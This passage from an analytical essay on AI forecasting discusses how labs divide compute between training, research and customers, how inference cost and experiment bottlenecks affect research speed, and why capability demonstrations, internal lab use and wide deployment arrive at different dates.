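A lab's AI researchers compete for chips with the experiments they want to run and with paying customers. Dean projected how a leading lab would divide its compute:

| Use | 2024 | 2026 | Late 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training runs | 40% | 40% | 20% |
| Generating training data | 20% | 20% | 22% |
| Research experiments | 4% | 6% | 35% |
| Running AI researchers | 1% | 4% | 6% |
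| Serving customers | 33% | 28% | 13% |
| Monitoring AI | 2% | 2% | 4% |

The share of chips used to run AI researchers stays near 6% throughout 2027, even though they do almost all the research by the end of the year. Dean explains that running more of them would leave too few chips for their experiments.

A simple model shows how inference cost affects this choice. Suppose

research progress = labor^a × experiments^b

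If a lab divides a fixed amount of compute between AI labor and experiments to maximize progress, labor's share is a ÷ (a + b), where a and b are the exponents on labor and experiments. This share doesn't depend on how much compute each AI researcher needs. If each needs ten times as much, the lab has a tenth as much labor, and progress slows by a factor of 10^a. Dean's figures for late 2027 put labor's share at 6/41, or about 15%. If that split is the best one and a + b = 1, the tenfold increase makes progress about 29% slower. If labor and experiments matter equally (a = b = 0.5), progress is 68% slower.

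Serving customers takes capacity from research now, but the revenue can buy more capacity later. Dean expected a leading lab to hold back its best models in 2027 and use them for research. Dean's 2026 figure for serving customers, 28%, is close to what Anthropic reported for the first half of that year, when 27% of its compute and infrastructure spending was counted as cost of revenue. Anthropic's true share for serving customers could be higher.

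A lab can run its own models at cost, while everyone else pays the list price. But if the lab's data centers are full, using chips for research means turning away paying customers, so a chip shortage removes much of this advantage.

### Whether labor can replace compute

The importance of inference cost depends on how much additional researchers can achieve without additional experiments. Kokotajlo and Lifland estimate that a superhuman coder would make coding about 100 times as fast but research only five times as fast, because people would still have to choose experiments and wait for results. In the simplest version of this bottleneck, coding takes up a fraction f of the work and

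speedup = 1 ÷ (1 − f + f ÷ coding speedup)

A fivefold speedup then implies that f is about 81%. If AI labor cost ten times as much and coding became only ten times as fast, research would still be 3.7 times as fast, because the cost of coding has little effect once coding is no longer the main constraint.

The AI Futures Model treats labor and compute as slight complements, so each is worth more when the other is plentiful, and labor alone can achieve only a limited amount. At the model's median setting, unlimited coding labor would make experimental work about 88 times as fast if labor and compute have equal weights today, but only about four times as fast if compute has 80% of the weight. The forecasters' 90% interval for the speed of research with unlimited coding labor is similarly wide, from 2 to 201 times the current rate.

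METR's simple model has no such limit because it uses a Cobb-Douglas function, like the equation above for dividing a lab's compute. In this model, enough labor can make up for any shortage of experiments, although each further gain requires much more labor.

Eli Lifland expects labs with abundant AI labor to move toward research that needs fewer experiments, which would speed up takeoff. A commenter on the AI Futures Model suggests that superhuman researchers might also learn to get the same information from smaller experiments. However, adding experiment compute to the model made its median date for a superhuman coder about a year later than in the AI 2027 version.

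OpenAI's experience suggests that research output does not grow in proportion to inference. According to Tunguz, OpenAI spent 40 times as much on agents' compute and got three times as many hours of work. People still had to intervene in more than half of the successful tasks that lasted four to eight hours. The agents may have been doing harder work than before, so the figures do not show that the same work became 13 times as expensive per hour.

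Whether labor can replace experiments in AI research matters more for the speed of takeoff than for its starting date. If experiments are the main constraint, a lab gains little from running millions of copies of an AI, and a tenfold change in inference cost makes only a modest difference. If labor can largely replace experiments, the number of copies determines how fast research goes, and inference cost becomes one of the most important numbers in the forecast.

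### Buying a capability early

Inference scaling can also make a capability available sooner, because a lab can pay for more inference before a cheaper model exists. By Ord's rule, 100 times as much inference is worth about 25 times as much pretraining compute. If a lab's compute grows 3.4-fold a year and better algorithms make training six times as efficient each year, its effective compute grows about 20-fold a year. Using 100 times as much inference would then give the lab capabilities about a year before its ordinary models have them. This makes sense for a few very valuable tasks, even if it would be far too expensive for everyday use.

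The clearest example is the Navier–Stokes problem, a question about the equations of fluid flow. Live Science reported in September 2026 that about 10,000 OpenAI agents solved it in 88 hours. That is 880,000 agent-hours, or about 440 years of full-time work for one person. At $10 per agent-hour, the run would have cost $8.8 million, a large sum for a mathematics department but a small one for OpenAI. The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster says OpenAI took up the method after hearing of his unpublished work, which OpenAI denies having seen. The run may therefore overstate what the agents could do without an outside idea.

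By the same figures, 10,000 agents working all year could finish about 100 projects of that size, so paying for a result once is different from having it widely available.

AI research is another use that labs will pay for early, because a better model can be worth billions of dollars. In a September 2026 post on the pace of AI development, Anthropic estimated that Claude had led 26% of the company's research and development work in August, up from less than 1% in February. The estimate relies on ratings by Anthropic's own models, and people supervised the work. It measures Claude's share of the work, not how much faster research became. If Claude's share had taken no time and the rest had taken as long as before, research would have been about 35% faster. The real gain could be lower because supervision and experiments take time, or higher if Claude also helped with work that people led.

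### Three dates

A forecast for AI needs three separate dates, unlike one for ordinary software, where a working program can reach its first user and its millionth at almost the same time.

| Date | What has to be true | Example from 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| First demonstration | Someone can afford to do the task once | The Navier–Stokes run |
| Use inside labs | The work is worth more to a lab than the chips it uses | Claude leading 26% of Anthropic's research work |
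| Wide use | The AI costs less than ordinary workers, including checking, and there are enough chips | AI coding tools, which many companies use but some ration |

Suppose that when an AI can first do a job, it costs $10,000, and a person would charge $500. A lab that needs the result quickly would pay up to $5,000. If the AI's cost falls tenfold a year, the lab starts using it after about four months, while employers who won't pay more than $500 wait about 16 months.

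Even when the price is low enough for wide use, a shortage of chips can delay it. One milestone in *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* is an AI that could automate 95% of remote jobs in the US. An AI qualifies if it could do any 10% of remote jobs within that 95% using half of the country's AI compute, even if there isn't enough compute to do all 95% at once. An AI that only just qualified would need 4.75 times the country's entire AI compute to do them all. If compute grew 2.25-fold a year, as Dean projects for the whole world, building that much would take about 1.9 years. If better algorithms also tripled the AI's efficiency each year, it would take about ten months.

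A system must be affordable for a lab to count as a superhuman coder or an Automated Coder, so forecasts of these milestones are about use inside labs. An expensive demonstration could come a year or more earlier without contradicting the forecasts, and wide use could come later.

The public may not see these dates in order. A lab can use a new model for research without releasing it, and the EU's rules require oversight only once a company places a model on the European market. Outsiders might then learn of a capability only after it has sped up a lab's research for months. Ord therefore recommends requiring companies to disclose what their current systems can do and how they plan to improve them in the near term.
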